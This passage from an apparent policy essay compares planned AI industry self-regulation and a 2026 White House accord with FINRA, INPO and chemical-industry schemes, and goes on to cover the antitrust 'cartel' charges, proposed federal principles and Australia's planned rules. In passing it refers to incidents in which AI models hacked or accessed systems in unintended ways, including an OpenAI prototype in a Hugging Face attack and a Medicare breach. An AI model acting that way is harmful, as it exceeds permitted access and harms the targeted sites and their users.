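The SEC's supervision has mattered. In 1996 it found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police Nasdaq dealers who were coordinating prices at investors' expense. The SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on supervision over five years. Without an agency above it, the association would have had much less reason to admit that it had been lenient with its own members.

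The AI companies copied FINRA's funding model and its role in setting standards, but the body they were planning in September had no compulsory membership and no government agency overseeing it as the SEC oversees FINRA. A purely private body may also find it hard to gain FINRA's powers later. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A law that let an AI body keep models off the market would probably need to provide a similar right of review.

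The lack of government oversight doesn't by itself mean the plan will fail. INPO doesn't answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission either, but the commission's power to close reactors backs it up. A private AI body could work the same way if some agency had clear authority to stop a dangerous model. The interventions in the summer of 2026 suggest that the federal government can already apply pressure, but Axios called them improvised, and improvised interventions are hard for companies to predict.

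### The White House accord

The administration did support a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

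The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
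- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies clearly made the promise about hacking in response to that summer's incidents, and it covers training as well as released products. They also agreed to meet to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

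The accord's weakness is that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit even if one set itself a much easier test. Responsible Care's certification has the same problem.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

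When they met officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised. But they don't cover publishing the auditor's findings, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

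### The plans beside the older schemes

| | INPO | Responsible Care (US) | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Permanent staff and peers from other plants visit every site | Outside auditors check management systems | Would certify outside auditors; whether it would inspect companies itself is not public | An auditor chosen by each company |
| Sanctions | Grades revealed to other chief executives; no power to fine | Expulsion possible, but apparently never used | Not public | None |
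| Shared liability | Owners of large reactors share the cost of a major accident | None | None reported | None |
| Insurance | An insurer owned by the utilities charges better plants less | No linked insurer | None reported | None |
| Separation from lobbying | Separate from the industry's lobby group | Run by the trade association that lobbies for the industry | Not public | No separate body |
| Regulator behind it | Can close a reactor | Agencies regulate the plants but don't run the scheme | None planned above it | A White House task force follows progress |

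The Standards Authority could still turn out better than this suggests. If it sent its own inspectors and reported their findings to every member's chief executive, it would have two of INPO's most useful features without any new law. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so their leaders could easily meet in one room.

### The "cartel" and the "moat"

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate", according to CNA.

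This worry is reasonable because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for a startup. If big customers insisted on certification, a voluntary standard could keep small companies out of the market. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but he isn't opposed to every joint commitment. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere signed the voluntary "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta did not sign it.

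Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. The FTC enforces competition law and is investigating several AI companies. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, went further in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

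Competition law is an obstacle, as it was for the chemical and oil industries. Rivals can usually agree on how to test a product, but an agreement to delay their products is much riskier, even for the sake of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence when a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price. A private AI body would therefore have the most trouble getting every company to slow down together, which is what some safety advocates want most.

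Government supervision partly answers both Gomez and Ferguson. The SEC has to consider whether FINRA's rules burden competition unnecessarily, and smaller firms can complain to it. The three AI companies made the cartel charge harder to answer by dropping federal oversight.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that industry pay for shared testing equipment, while funding for deciding what counts as safe comes only from neutral sources. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding because testing needs expensive computers and people whom AI companies would otherwise hire. Splitting the costs would meet most of that need without letting companies finance the drafting of their own standards.

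Meta's position is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later he signed the accord and called it a significant positive step. He may have preferred the accord because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls, whereas a standards body might let competitors influence Meta's. A standards body without Meta would lack the full membership that INPO had from the start.

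Senator Bernie Sanders objected from the other side, calling for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". He and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would need a workable definition of such systems, and other countries could still build them. But the head of one of the three companies largely agrees with Sanders's criticism of voluntary standards, which doesn't depend on the ban.

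### How AI differs from reactors and chemicals

Unlike a reactor, which can do little harm before it starts up, an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. Hassabis's review in the 30 days before release would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a prototype that OpenAI said it never intended to release. To prevent a repeat, inspectors would need to see how companies use models internally, including in their own tests.

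An AI standards body would also have to work faster than INPO, which visits each plant every two years. Developers replace their models within months and may change them between tests, so a certificate can soon be out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations says developers give outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements.

American utilities mostly didn't compete with one another when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing each other their plants. AI companies compete for customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn things at Anthropic that would help OpenAI compete. Permanent inspectors would avoid this problem, but the standards body would have to match the companies' pay.

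Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices, though the only evidence he offers is his own experience. This effect is plausible for practices that job applicants can see, but it would be weaker for internal monitoring, which they can't easily judge.

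The largest difference may be who pays for an accident. Congress made nuclear companies share the cost of a disaster, and a similar rule could give AI companies a financial reason to inspect one another. Suppose there are six developers. The one responsible for an accident pays the first $1 billion of claims, and all six share the rest equally. If there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $10 billion of harm, the shared part costs:

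expected cost per company = 2% × ($10 billion − $1 billion) ÷ 6 = $30 million a year

Inspections that halved the risk would save each company $15 million a year, or $90 million in total, close to INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million. The savings figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. Splitting the bill equally would be unfair to a small developer, so a real scheme might divide it by revenue or computing power. Insurers would still need to charge careless companies more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does.

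None of the companies' published proposals seems to include shared liability. It would probably be unpopular with the most careful developer, which would be promising to pay for its rivals' mistakes.

### Asking for a law while paying for elections

The companies say they want binding rules. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, the three leaders each proposed a different model. Amodei wanted an agency like the FAA, with the power to block a release from the first day. Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own staff to certify the 737 MAX, which makes it a less reassuring model.

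On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A powerful new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to improve later models.
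- The government could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety.

He also argued that the public is at risk if even one company breaks a voluntary commitment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This free-rider problem is the best argument against relying on the accord he had signed two months earlier.

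The proposal would still let states pass tougher laws, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the federal rules. These two provisions also make it look less like an attempt to head off stricter rules, because an industry that only wanted protection would usually ask for federal law to override state laws and for compliance to shield it from liability.

Anthropic is trying out some of the rules on itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and plans to test a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter period is compatible with sincerity on his part, because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, while a law would delay them all. It also suggests roughly how much the company thinks it can do for safety on its own.

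Grande (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders renewed their own call for tighter rules the same day. The company's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 it opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Calling for national rules can therefore also be a way to get rid of stricter state ones.

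The industry's election spending gives some support to both comparisons. Leading the Future, a political fund that prefers a single national framework to separate state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money and later signed the accord for the company. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds for state elections.

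Anthropic's spending is at least consistent with what its leader asks for, though the company could gain from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. OpenAI can fairly say that Brockman's donations are personal. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict bill may pay more attention to what happened to Bores than to an essay by Altman.

Congress may soon test these positions. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders have supported a bill on AI. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. The details, particularly whether a bill overrides state laws and whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, will be a better test than general statements of support.

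### Australia's plan for compulsory rules

Without waiting for the industry's body, the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The announcement followed a review of the Medicare breach. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties".

According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to control security throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Several of these duties overlap with the White House accord, but companies would also have to report incidents to the government and could be punished if they didn't.

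The Australian government has not said which companies would count as frontier developers, how quickly they would have to report an incident or how large the penalties would be. It has accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reforms. One option would make it an offence for a company to develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

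An Australian law could not reach every developer whose agents might attack an Australian website, because some won't do business in the country. It should work better on a company like OpenAI, which would have to give up its Australian customers to avoid the rules.

Harsher penalties could also make companies more reluctant to report. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting regulators' use of voluntarily disclosed information against the company that disclosed it. The government has agreed to explore such protections but has not promised to include them. American aviation already gives this kind of protection to pilots who report honest mistakes.
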